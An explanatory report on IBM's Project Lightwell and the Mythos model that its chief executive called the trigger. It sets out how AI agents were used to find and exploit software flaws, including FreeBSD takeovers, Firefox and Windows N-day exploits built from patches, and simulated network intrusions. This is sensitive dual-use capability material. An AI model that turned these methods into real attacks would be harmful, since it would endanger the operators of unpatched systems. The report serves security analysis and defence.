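# Why IBM's chief executive called Mythos the trigger for Project Lightwell

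## What Krishna said and the terms needed to follow it

Project Lightwell is a commercial programme for finding and fixing security flaws in open-source software, whose source code anyone may read, use and change, and which is often maintained by volunteers. The American technology company IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat announced it on 28 May 2026. In the press release, IBM (2026) described a $5 billion commitment backed by more than 20,000 engineers, and a subscription service that would give companies tested fixes for the open-source code they run. On the same day, Arvind Krishna, IBM's chairman and chief executive, told the business news channel CNBC that "Mythos was the critical triggering factor on this." Mythos is an AI model that the company Anthropic had announced about seven weeks earlier.

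Telecom Live's *IBM invests $5 billion to protect open-source software from AI threats* and Open Source For You's *IBM Unveils Massive Open Source Cyber Defence Initiative After AI Warning* both carry the wording, which Telecom Live attributes to an exclusive CNBC interview. Both also report Krishna's remark that large language models (the kind of AI system to which Mythos belongs) are now "remarkably adept at finding vulnerabilities", meaning software flaws that an attacker could use to do harm. Telecom Live also mentions exploiting security gaps, but outside the quotation marks, so the words that Krishna certainly spoke are about finding flaws. Another remark in Open Source For You is also about finding them: Krishna expects Lightwell's first customers to use the latest tools to search for vulnerabilities that have no patch yet. Krishna may still have had attacks in mind, since a flaw that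 nobody could exploit would hardly justify $5 billion, but the quotation alone does not show which of the model's abilities mattered most.

IBM was more reserved in its written release, which said that advances in frontier AI, meaning the most capable current models, were speeding up both the discovery and the exploitation of vulnerabilities. Its only example was Mythos Preview, which Krishna calls Mythos. IBM also cited Anthropic's figure of nearly 3,900 serious vulnerabilities in open-source software, presenting it as a plain count although it is a projection from a checked sample. Krishna is quoted in the release as describing an "inflection point" for open source, but the quotation doesn't mention Mythos. Free Malaysia Today's *IBM to boost open-source security with US$5bil project* (2026) likewise linked the project to reports about "recent AI models", in the plural. The release therefore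 presents Lightwell as a response to a trend, and the claim that a single model triggered it comes from one sentence Krishna spoke.

In another interview that day, reported in Axios' *IBM launches $5 billion AI push to combat cyber threats*, Krishna said there had been many conversations with very senior people in government "ever since Mythos came out", and that IBM had suggested something like Lightwell as one possible response. The White House was undecided at the time. Axios reported that it had withdrawn an executive order on AI the week before, after internal disagreements over how to deal with the cybersecurity fears. The White House had issued an order by 2 June, and Krishna (2026) welcomed it in *IBM Statement on A.I. Executive Order*.

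Krishna's remark about government is weaker than the one he made to CNBC, because he used Mythos to date the conversations and did not say that it caused the project. The remark does show that IBM had developed the idea enough to present it to officials some time before 28 May, but not when the company first had it.

### The companies and the model

IBM sells software, consulting and computing infrastructure to large organisations, including banks, telecommunications companies and governments. It helps them use large AI models, whoever makes them. It does not compete with Anthropic in building the largest models, as Krishna said in a June podcast interview, Masters of Scale's *IBM’s $10 billion bet on what comes after AI*. In the same interview, Krishna qualified the CNBC statement, saying that experts could already use other models to find what Mythos found. According to Masters of Scale,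 Krishna founded IBM's security software business and later led the company's $34 billion purchase of Red Hat.

Red Hat packages and tests open-source programs such as the Linux operating system, and sells companies subscriptions for support and patches. The programs are free, so customers pay for the assurance that someone will maintain them. Axios noted that before Lightwell, Red Hat's security tools had focused on software running within its own platforms.

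Anthropic is a Californian AI developer whose models carry the name Claude. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, described Mythos Preview on the day of its announcement as a general-purpose model similar to Claude Opus 4.6, one of its predecessors. Anthropic nevertheless held it back from general release because of its skill with security flaws. The company reported that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser when a user directed it to. When Krishna says that Mythos "came out", he means this restricted release. The public still could not use the model in late May.

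Krishna was talking about what the model can do. No Mythos incident or breach prompted Lightwell, although *IBM’s Open-Source Cybersecurity Initiative Project Lightwell Gains Major Bank Support* (2026), a market note that reads like automated text, referred to a "Mythos incident" on the day of the announcement.

Anthropic's Project Glasswing programme gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had equally powerful tools. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists the launch partners as Anthropic itself, Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. About 50 organisations had access in the first round, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced roughly 150 more on 2 June, five days after Lightwell.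 The partners run the model on their own code. Anthropic has separately used it to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, which produced the figure of nearly 3,900 in IBM's press release.

IBM is not on the list of Glasswing launch partners, but an undated company page, *Putting frontier AI to work to strengthen defenses*, reports that IBM has been participating in Glasswing and has used the work to harden its own products. The press release for Lightwell also acknowledges lessons from Glasswing and from OpenAI's comparable programme, Trust Access for Cyber. So by 28 May IBM was drawing on more than Anthropic's public announcements, and on the work of more than one laboratory. JPMorganChase, one of the eleven financial companies that IBM named as early adopters of Lightwell, was a Glasswing launch partner and so had been close to Mythos from the start.

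### From a flaw in a library to a patch in a bank

Most of the argument about Lightwell is about what happens between the discovery of a flaw and its repair. Suppose a bank has a program that customers use to send in documents, and the program uses an outside library, a ready-made piece of code, to unpack compressed files. The library is a dependency, which means outside software that the program needs in order to run. Two volunteers wrote the library and maintain it in their spare time. They and their project are the upstream, the source from which the bank and thousands of other users get their copies.

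The bank's developers may never have chosen the library. A program often depends on one component, which depends on another, which brings in a third that nobody at the company has read. IBM says it uses more than 62,000 open-source packages and claims deep expertise in just over 10,000, or about one in six. In the same release, IBM says more than 90% of Fortune 500 companies rely on open-source software, a figure it took from the statistics website Worldmetrics.

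Each compressed file begins with a number for how much memory its contents will need. The library reserves that much memory and copies the contents in. The vulnerability is that it doesn't check whether they fit, so if the number is too small, the excess overwrites memory that the program uses for something else. A damaged file that triggers this by accident will only crash the program. An exploit is working code or input that uses a vulnerability to achieve an attacker's aim. Here it would be a file whose excess bytes land exactly where the program looks for its next instruction, so that the bank's server carries out the attacker's commands. Building such a file is a separate task from finding the missing check, and usually a harder one, because modern systems have defences against this kind of takeover.

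On day 0 an outside researcher notices the missing check, with or without the help of an AI model. At this point the flaw is a zero-day, a vulnerability unknown to the software's maintainers, so no patch exists. If a criminal group has also noticed the flaw, the bank can rely only on its other defences.

The researcher's next task is triage: checking whether a reported vulnerability is real, how severe it is and how soon someone must fix it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the programme's first progress report, describes this process for flaws that Mythos Preview finds. Anthropic or an outside security firm first reproduces the problem and reassesses its severity, then looks for an existing fix, and only then writes a detailed report to the maintainers. They take this care because maintainers of open-source projects already receive a flood of poor AI-generated bug reports from other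 people, and every false one takes up a volunteer's time.

If triage takes three days, the researcher writes privately to the two volunteers on day 3 and agrees with them on a date for going public. This process, called coordinated disclosure, begins an embargo, the period in which the vulnerability and its fix stay within a limited group. The flaw is no longer strictly a zero-day, because the software's maintainers know about it, but the bank is as exposed as before and does not know it.

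By the convention Anthropic describes, people who find a vulnerability publish it 90 days after discovering it, or, if a patch arrives sooner, about 45 days after the patch. The 90-day limit keeps maintainers from ignoring a report indefinitely, and the 45-day delay gives users time to update before the details are public. Serious flaws that Anthropic finds with Mythos Preview take two weeks on average to patch. If the volunteers keep to that pace, they release a corrected version of the library on day 17, and the full written account follows around day 62. If they had produced no patch, the researcher would still have published on day 90, and the bank would have learned of a flaw it had no way to patch.

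The release on day 17 ends the embargo on the fix. Because the code is open source, anyone can compare the old version with the new, see that the volunteers have added a size check, and work out what sort of file the old version would have mishandled. The flaw is now in effect an N-day, a vulnerability that is public but not yet patched on every system. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic's security researchers, argues that N-days are in some ways the more dangerous kind of vulnerability, because the patch gives attackers a roadmap to the bug. It adds that a great deal of real harm comes from such flaws.

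Meanwhile, the bank has to learn that the new version exists, find out which of its programs contain the library, test that the update breaks nothing in them, and wait for a moment when it can restart a payment system. Suppose it finishes on day 80. The patch gap, the time between a fix's publication and its installation on the systems that need it, is then 63 days. For the last 18 of those days, attackers can work from the researcher's full account as well as the code. The bank remains open to attack for all 63 days, even though the volunteers and the researcher have followed convention in full.

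An AI model can shift this calendar at two points. It can bring day 0 forward by finding flaws that people would have found later or never, and it can shorten the time an attacker needs after day 17 to turn a published fix into a working exploit. Krishna's words to CNBC fit the first, but the second was also on public record by then. In a 22 May update, which IBM's press release cites, Anthropic had warned that models of this class greatly reduce the time and cost of finding and exploiting flaws, making slow patching more dangerous. It had also cited two academic benchmarks of exploit writing on which Mythos Preview did best. A study of N-days followed on 8 June, eleven days after the interview. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reported the finding by Xiao and colleagues that the model could turn newly disclosed flaws into working exploits in hours instead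 of weeks. Krishna cannot have been reacting to that study, but he could well have known of the earlier warning.

### From 7 April to 28 May

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing together on 7 April 2026, and IBM responded publicly within three days. *Open Source, After Mythos* (Thomas, 2026), an essay by the head of IBM's software business, opened by arguing that openness becomes a practical need rather than a matter of ideology once other systems and whole markets depend on a technology, and that AI was now reaching that point. So senior people at IBM were treating Mythos as significant for open source, and saying so under the company's name, well before IBM had Lightwell to sell.

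Anthropic reported the first results from Glasswing on 22 May. It said that it and its partners had found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities, and that progress now depended on how fast people could verify, disclose and patch them. IBM and Red Hat announced Lightwell on 28 May, 51 days after Mythos was announced.

Six days is very little time to conceive a $5 billion programme and sign up eleven large financial companies to try it. The number IBM quoted in its press release is therefore unlikely to have started the project, unless IBM had seen the results privately beforehand, as a participant in Glasswing might have. If Mythos was the trigger, the April announcement and whatever IBM learned in the following weeks are more plausible causes. Fifty-one days is still quick for a company of IBM's size, but it is much easier to believe because IBM already employed the engineers and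 had a business patching open-source software.

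## What Mythos could find and exploit

Krishna told CNBC that language models had become good at finding vulnerabilities. An attacker also has to confirm that a flaw is real and then build an exploit for it. The evidence that Mythos Preview surpassed earlier models is much stronger for building exploits than for finding flaws.

In the example of the bank's unpacking library, finding the flaw means noticing the missing size check. Proving it means making a file that crashes the program, which shows that the flaw exists and that data from outside can reach it. Security researchers call such a file a proof of concept. Exploiting the flaw means building the file that takes over the server.

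Many flaws only let an attacker cause a crash. To get through a system's defences, an attacker usually has to combine smaller gains, such as reading one piece of memory that should be off limits and changing another. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic's biggest worry in its internal tests was Mythos Preview's ability to turn flaws into such gains and combine them into complete attacks. They gave this ability as one of the main reasons for the restricted release. When IBM's chief executive credited Mythos with triggering Lightwell, he spoke instead about its ability to find flaws.

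### How Anthropic searched for flaws

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) explained their method in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced the model. They put a project's source code and a running copy of the program in a container, a software environment closed off from the internet and other systems. Inside it they ran Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for letting a model edit files and run commands, with Mythos Preview as the model. Their one-paragraph prompt essentially asked it to find a security vulnerability.

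A large project can have thousands of files, most of no interest to an attacker, so the model first ranked every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw. A file ranked 1 might only define constants, while one ranked 5 might process raw data from the internet or check who is logging in. The researchers then ran many copies of the model at once, starting with the highest-ranked files, and gave each copy a different file to focus on so that they would be less likely to report the same bug.

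Each copy worked as an agent, carrying out a long series of steps on its own. It read the code, guessed what might be wrong, and ran the program to test the guess, adding debugging code where that helped. It then either reported that it had found nothing or wrote a bug report with a proof of concept and steps to reproduce the problem. A final agent, also running Mythos Preview, checked whether the reported bug was real and interesting, to filter out genuine bugs that would affect almost nobody.

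The tests against the running program matter because a language model can write a convincing description of a bug that doesn't exist. Most of the flaws in the April assessment are memory errors like the one in the bank's library. AddressSanitizer, a tool that detects when a program touches memory it shouldn't, can confirm these with little doubt. No such tool exists for flaws of logic, such as a login page that lets people in without a password, and Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot confirm those as reliably. Human experts also reviewed 198 of the model's reports. Their severity ratings matched the model's exactly in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%.

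Anthropic had used the same simple set-up for earlier searches with weaker models. That makes it easier to credit the better results to Mythos Preview itself, although paying for more runs also helps a search find more.

### A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD

The best-known result of the April search was a flaw in how OpenBSD handles TCP, the rules computers use to exchange data reliably over the internet. OpenBSD is a free operating system with a strong reputation for security, and it often runs on firewalls and routers. TCP numbers the data it sends, and the receiver acknowledges what has arrived. Originally, a receiver that missed a packet could acknowledge only the data before it, so the sender had to resend the missing packet and everything after it. A 1996 extension, which OpenBSD added in 1998, lets the receiver also report later data that has arrived, so the sender resends only what is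 missing.

The sending computer keeps a list of gaps in the data the receiver has acknowledged. When the receiver acknowledged a range of data, OpenBSD checked that the end of the range was within the data it had recently sent, but not the start. On its own, this was almost harmless, because acknowledging a range that starts before the recently sent data has the same effect as acknowledging one that starts at its beginning.

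A second mistake came later in the same code. If a single report both closed the only gap on the list and opened a new one, OpenBSD tried to attach the new gap to an entry it had just deleted, and the machine crashed. To trigger this, the reported stretch had to start before the gap and also after everything the receiver had acknowledged so far. Both comparisons could come out true because TCP's numbers restart from zero after reaching their maximum, and the start could be far enough outside the expected range. A check on the start would have rejected any such value.

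Either mistake could seem harmless to a reviewer, because the missing check had no visible effect and the crash depended on a condition that no ordinary number can meet. Automated testing was unlikely to help. In *OpenBSD 7.9*, an article for the German technology site Heise, Plura points out that random tests would have had to hit an extreme value that real traffic never contains. Plura thinks the crash probably never happened in practice.

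OpenBSD's developers published a fix on 25 March 2026, 13 days before Anthropic's announcement. It took three lines of code, by Plura's account, and was labelled a "reliability fix". OpenBSD (2026) describes the problem as invalid TCP packets that could crash the kernel, the core of the operating system. An outsider could therefore have repeatedly knocked a machine offline, which is serious for a firewall, but could not have taken it over. The most famous flaw that Mythos found is thus one that it proved but did not exploit, and it was also the most serious flaw that the model found in OpenBSD.

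The search took about a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000 in total, and also produced several dozen other findings. The run that found this flaw cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues warn that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. The $20,000 total is a fairer measure of the cost, and a large company or a well-funded criminal group could afford it.

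Mythos found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a library that many services use to process video, over several hundred runs that cost roughly $10,000. Extensive automated testing had missed the flaw, even though whole research papers have been written on how to test such libraries. This flaw also led only to a crash, and the researchers thought it would be hard to turn into a working exploit.

### From a crash to control

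The researchers used the same method on FreeBSD, another free operating system, adding only a request to write exploits so that they could report the most severe flaws first. Mythos Preview found a 17-year-old flaw in the part of the system that shares files over a network. The code copied incoming data into a space too small for it, the same kind of mistake as in the bank's library. After several hours, with no help beyond the first instruction, the model produced an exploit that gave a stranger on the internet full control of the server.

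Carlini and colleagues call this exploit relatively straightforward because the defences that normally stop such an attack happened not to cover that piece of code. They say they might have expected those defences to work from reading the code. Only the attempt to write an exploit showed that the flaw was critical. Defenders can therefore also use the ability to write exploits to learn which of many crashes they need to fix first.

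The model found flaws in the Linux kernel that an attacker could trigger remotely, but even after several thousand scans it could not turn any of them into a remote takeover, because Linux's layered defences stopped it. In nearly a dozen cases, though, it combined two to four flaws into an exploit that gives an ordinary user complete control of a Linux machine. To use such an exploit against the bank, an attacker would first need some other way onto the server.

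Cases like these show only what the model could do at its best. Anthropic made two comparisons with earlier models to measure how often it succeeded and how much better it was.

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser within two weeks. It then asked the model to write exploits for those bugs. Anthropic spent about $4,000 on several hundred attempts, and two worked. The company concluded that the model was far better at finding flaws than at exploiting them, and that this gave defenders the advantage, but it doubted the gap would last very long. In April, it repeated the exercise with Mythos Preview, which produced 181 working exploits and achieved partial control in another 29 attempts.

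The system card for Mythos Preview, in which Anthropic reports its tests of the model, describes how the test worked. The model started with crashes that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 147, sorted into 50 groups, and made five attempts from each group, 250 in all. An attempt counted as a full success if the model's code copied a secret file, which code on a web page should never be able to do. By that measure, Mythos Preview succeeded in 72% of its attempts, against less than 1% for Opus 4.6. Because the models started from known crashes, the test measured only their ability to exploit flaws, not to find them.

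The figure of 181 counts successful attempts, though, not distinct flaws. Anthropic found that almost every success relied on the same two bugs, whichever group of crashes the attempt started from. When the testers removed those two, complete exploits fell to 4.4% of attempts, according to *Firefox 147*, a web page that gives the percentages from the system card's charts. The model still gained at least partial control in 85% of attempts. Over both versions of the test, Mythos Preview used four different bugs to run its own code, and Opus 4.6 used one. So the jump from 2 to 181 mostly measures how reliably the newer model recognised and exploited the weakest points. Real attackers need that skill too, since one good flaw is enough for them.

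The Firefox test was also easier than a real attack. It used only the part of the browser that runs JavaScript, the programming language of web pages, without the sandbox that normally keeps a compromised page away from the rest of the computer. A real attacker would need a second exploit to escape the sandbox. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), by Firefox's developer, Mozilla, notes that an attacker would likewise have to combine the sandbox escapes found in Firefox with other exploits to compromise the whole browser. Carlini and colleagues reported that in other tests Mythos Preview had written browser exploits that escaped the sandbox, but they withheld the details because the flaws had not yet been fixed.

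In Anthropic's other comparison, the models had to find the flaws as well. The company ran them on about a thousand open-source projects that already undergo constant automated testing, with one attempt at each of roughly 7,000 entry points, the places where a program takes in outside data. It graded the worst result of each attempt from 1, a basic crash, to 5, full control of the program. Opus 4.6 and a smaller model, Sonnet 4.6, each reached level 1 in 150 to 175 cases, level 2 in about 100, and level 3 once. Mythos Preview produced 595 crashes at levels 1 and 2 and a handful at levels 3 and 4, and it took full control of ten separate, fully patched targets.

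The model produced a little more than twice as many simple crashes as its predecessors, while full takeovers rose from none to ten. Ten takeovers across 7,000 entry points is a low rate, so most entry points withstood a single attempt. But an attacker could try more than once, and other companies' programs often depend on this kind of code.

Two outside benchmarks addressed some weaknesses of the Firefox test, and the model's results on them are harder to attribute to luck with a couple of bugs. Cheng and colleagues published those results on 22 May, six days before IBM's announcement. In ExploitBench, from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, models try to exploit 41 flaws in V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, with V8's internal sandbox switched on. Mythos Preview gained full control of the engine in 21 cases. No other model did so with the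 standard set-up, though one did so twice with a private set-up. In ExploitGym, which the University of California, Berkeley developed with several partners, models have two hours to exploit each of 898 known flaws, with some defences switched off. Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 cases and Opus 4.6 in 15.

Epoch AI, a research group, published a broader review, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), on 11 June, too late to influence IBM. It combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit writing, into one index. On that index, the version of Mythos Preview that Glasswing partners received was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. Epoch AI was less sure about Mythos's advantage in finding vulnerabilities. Reports of serious vulnerabilities from 21 large organisations rose to 142% above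 their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but spending on the search had also risen sharply, and earlier models were already good at finding them. Epoch AI saw the clearest improvement in Mythos's low rate of false alarms and its judgement of severity, both of which would reduce the human work of triage.

### Attacks on whole networks

All these tests concern single programs. A criminal who breaks into a company usually wants to move from the first machine to others to reach something valuable, and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested that part of an attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* used two kinds of exercise. In the simpler kind, a model has to break into a small target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, none of which any model had completed before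 April 2025.

The other kind is a cyber range, a simulated network of several computers. AISI built one called "The Last Ones" to resemble a company's network. It takes 32 steps to get from reconnaissance to complete control, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in three of ten attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best, Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed at a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates a site with industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so AISI warns against concluding that the model is bad at attacking industrial systems.

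This first evaluation understated the model's abilities. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower" in three of ten. According to Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, the institute published this update on 13 May, 15 days before Lightwell. Epoch AI adds that some early comparisons used a weaker version than Glasswing partners received, which may explain why some people saw little difference between Mythos Preview and its rivals.

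In both ranges the model started with access to the network, so AISI did not test how it would get in. Nobody was defending the network, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself once it had access, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one. A large bank has staff and software watching for intruders, so the result applies less directly to Lightwell's early adopters than to smaller firms. It does show how much harm an attacker could do after getting in through an unpatched library.

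Later models have gone further. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that two OpenAI models had solved a harder range in every completed run. That range had stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The models ran without their usual safeguards against misuse. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching this time either, and that an error in the set-up gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start.

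### Exploits made from published fixes

In the April assessment, Carlini and colleagues had also tested Mythos Preview on N-days, which are flaws that already have a public fix. They gave it a list of 100 Linux kernel flaws from 2024 and 2025. The model picked out 40 that looked exploitable and tried to write an exploit for each that would give an ordinary user full control. More than half of the attempts succeeded. One of the harder exploits took less than a day and cost under $2,000. Some of the flaws were old enough that the model could have read about them in training, and in a few cases it referred to published explanations of how to exploit them.

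Xiao and colleagues tested the same ability more strictly in their 8 June study. The study came too late to have caused the investment, but it can show whether the fear of fast exploits was justified. The April results and ExploitBench, in which the models also receive the patch, were public early enough to have influenced the investment.

The researchers first took 18 security patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine. For each one, they gave the model the public code change, the name of the affected component, Mozilla's severity rating, and working copies of the engine from before and after the fix. They removed Mozilla's test for the bug because it would have revealed too much, and the model had no internet access. A proof of concept counted only if it crashed the old version but not the new one, which showed that the model had found the patched flaw rather than another bug.

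Mythos Preview produced valid crashes for 14 of the 18 patches. It produced the first in about 12 minutes and 13 within 40 minutes. Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic sells to the public, produced 11 in roughly twice that time, and the older Opus 4.5 produced 2. When the researchers repeated the test 50 times for each patch, Mythos Preview succeeded every time on seven patches, while Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 each did so on only one.

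The models then had to turn their crashes into exploits that could read a secret file outside the engine's reach. Mythos Preview wrote its first in just under an hour and eight in about 12 hours. Opus 4.8 wrote two, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 wrote one each, and the others wrote none. Anthropic had switched off its public models' safeguards for the test, so the results don't show what an ordinary customer could get those models to do.

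The speed matters because open-source fixes can become public before users receive them. For these patches, the median wait between a fix appearing in Mozilla's public source code and users receiving the new version of the browser was 19 days. An attacker watching the source code could therefore have had a working exploit for the engine while every user was still waiting for the update. Xiao and colleagues chose Firefox partly because it updates itself and is close to the best case for defenders.

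The second half of the study used 21 Windows kernel patches from January and February 2026, after every tested model's training data ended. Microsoft doesn't publish the source code of Windows, so the models had to compare the compiled programs from before and after each patch, using Microsoft's short public notices and the output of standard analysis tools. All 21 flaws let someone with an ordinary account gain more power over the machine. Mythos Preview used 18 of them to crash the kernel within six hours, for about $2,200. It then wrote eight complete exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the system, for about $15,700 in total, or roughly $2,000 each. The slowest took about 5.7 hours, according to Axios. Opus 4.8 came close several times but never completed an exploit.

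| Target | Patches tested | Crashes: Opus 4.8 | Crashes: Mythos Preview | Exploits: Opus 4.8 | Exploits: Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox JavaScript engine | 18 | 11 | 14 | 2 | 8 |
| Windows kernel | 21 | 15 | 18 | 0 | 8 |

The two models produced similar numbers of crashes but very different numbers of exploits, as in Anthropic's earlier comparisons. The Windows results also cast doubt on the common practice of using exploitability ratings to decide which patches can wait. Microsoft had rated exploitation as less likely or unlikely for 14 of the 21 flaws. Mythos Preview crashed the kernel through 13 of those 14 and wrote a full exploit for one rated "Exploitation Unlikely".

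Even a well-run patching system is slow by comparison. Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's service for updating a company's computers, typically takes seven days to get a patch to 90% of the devices, and it doesn't force a restart until day 11. The bank in the earlier example took 63 days to install its patch.

Xiao and colleagues conclude that one person with no special expertise could now turn a month's patches into working exploits in an afternoon, for a few thousand dollars. Their results support the claim about speed better than the claim about expertise, since specialists chose the patches, prepared the compiled code for analysis, and built test machines that reported every crash, and no beginner took part. The best evidence about beginners is an anecdote in the April assessment by Carlini and colleagues, who write that Anthropic engineers without security training asked the model for an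 exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning. The eight Windows exploits also cost $15,700 in total, somewhat more than the conclusion implies.

Besides writing an exploit, an attacker has to find machines that still run the old version, deliver the exploit to them and avoid detection. Xiao and colleagues tested none of these other steps. They argue that writing the exploit depended most on scarce experts, which is why making it easier matters so much. The other steps protect some targets more than others. The Windows exploits work only for someone who can already run a program on the machine, and the Firefox exploits would still have to get past the browser's sandbox. The bank's unpacking library is less protected because the bank invites customers to send it files, so an attacker could deliver the exploit as an ordinary document.

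## Whether Mythos did something new or made it easier

Krishna soon qualified his claim that Mythos had triggered Lightwell. He gave the Masters of Scale interview before an audience at IBM's Manhattan headquarters during New York Tech Week, and the podcast appeared in June 2026. The good news, he said, was that in IBM's work "for the last few months", Mythos had found nothing that other models "didn't and couldn't find", according to the Masters of Scale transcript. The bad news was that Mythos was far easier to use. Krishna said IBM's tens of thousands of experts at finding flaws with AI models could already do all this with other models, but with Mythos a person of average skill could do it too.

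The transcript is machine-made and the wording is unclear. Krishna may have meant that other models had found every flaw that Mythos found in IBM's tests. Or he may have meant that an expert could have found them with another model, which IBM could have judged only after it knew where the flaws were. The second claim would be much weaker, because a flaw is easier to see once somebody has pointed to the right piece of code.

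### IBM's access to the model

IBM's first public comments on Mythos relied on Anthropic's account. An essay by its software chief, Rob Thomas, which IBM (2026) published on 9 April, begins its description of what the model could do with "The company says". Anthropic had not named IBM among the launch partners two days earlier, but IBM may have been one of the more than 40 other organisations to which Anthropic had given access without naming them.

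On 19 May, nine days before the Lightwell announcement, IBM (2026) announced that it was a member of Project Glasswing. By then it was already finding and fixing flaws in widely used software and sending the fixes back to open-source projects. StorageReview's *IBM and Red Hat launch $5B Project Lightwell, join Anthropic's Project Glasswing* also puts IBM's entry shortly before the Lightwell announcement. Neither account says when the work began. Krishna's "last few months" would put the start in early April or even March. That is possible, since Anthropic wrote on 7 April that many partners had already used the model for several weeks. Krishna may also have been thinking of IBM's work with AI models in general.

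IBM did use several models. Jamie Thomas, IBM's enterprise security executive, describes a "multi-model approach" on the company's page about frontier AI, with Mythos Preview working alongside other models and conventional scanners. IBM was therefore in a good position to compare them. But the page doesn't include the number of flaws found, the names of the other models or how much effort went into each, so outsiders can't check Krishna's account of the result.

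IBM was also looking for flaws to repair, and a repair seldom requires a working exploit. Its staff could have used Mythos for months without seeing much of the model's ability to write exploits, which is where Anthropic's tests found the biggest improvement.

### Ability, skill and cost

A model can help attackers by raising the ceiling of ability, letting them carry out attacks that no one could before. It can lower the skill threshold, the minimum expertise needed to find or exploit a vulnerability with the tools available. It can also lower the cost per flaw, so people who already know how to attack can do it more often.

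A human specialist could already write an exploit for the bank's unpacking library. Suppose it takes three weeks. The bank faces more attacks from the same people if a model lets the specialist write ten in that time, and it faces new attackers if the model lets somebody who has never written an exploit produce one.

Krishna was worried about new attackers. He told Masters of Scale that states had been carrying out such attacks for decades, but that only three or four were capable of them, and that this number might rise to a couple of dozen. He gave no source for either figure. New capabilities would most help countries that already have experts, making them more dangerous without adding to their number. Lower costs might bring in a country that has a few specialists and little money. For the number to grow six- to eightfold, though, countries without such specialists would have to manage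 with ordinary programmers, so the attacks would have to require less skill.

Krishna could therefore say consistently that Mythos found nothing new and that it was alarming. The three effects are hard to separate, though, because the more a model can do alone, the less its user has to know. If an older model produces only a crash, an expert can write the rest of the exploit by hand, but a beginner can't. When Mythos Preview writes the whole exploit, it saves the expert some time and lets the beginner do something that was impossible for them before. Anthropic's exploit results are the best support for Krishna's worry, though they also seem to contradict his "good news".

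The worry also depends on who can get such a model. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, so a government outside that group gained nothing from it directly unless it stole the model. More states would become capable only if the models they could get had similar abilities.

### Attempts to find the same flaws with other models

Outside researchers began testing this within two days of Anthropic's announcement. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave eight small or cheap models the function containing the FreeBSD flaw, told them it handles data from the network, and asked them to assess it. All eight found the flaw. The smallest model costs 11 cents per million tokens, the fragments of text AI companies charge for. Once participants have used up their free credits, Mythos Preview costs $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written.

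The OpenBSD flaw was harder. Only one of the eight models, the open-weight GPT-OSS-120b, worked out the whole chain of mistakes, and another, Qwen3 32B, pronounced the code robust. (Anyone can download an open-weight model and run or modify it on their own computers.)

Sceptics widely cited Fort's test. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the models received a lot of help, including being told which code to examine and given hints about the kind of bug. Fort acknowledges that the test didn't show open models finding and exploiting the flaw from start to finish. His company, AISLE, builds a system that finds and patches vulnerabilities, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion that the system around a model matters more than the model.

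A reader then gave one of the small models the repaired FreeBSD code, and the model still reported a vulnerability. Fort repeated this with six models, three times each. All six found the flaw in the old code every time, but only GPT-OSS-120b recognised the repaired code as safe every time. Three raised a false alarm in all three runs. A model that calls everything vulnerable will never miss a flaw, so the perfect score in the first test is less impressive than it looks. The false alarms also affect the cost comparison, because a person has to check each one.

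In response to the objection about help, AISLE used a program that scans a whole codebase without telling the model where to look. AISLE's *System Over Model* reports that the program repeatedly detected the FreeBSD flaw with very small models and also found new bugs, which FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed. In *System Over Model, Tested*, an outside researcher, clearbluejar, ran the program on about 50 FreeBSD files with two open-weight models. Both seemed at first to have missed the flaw, but a second run cast doubt on that result.

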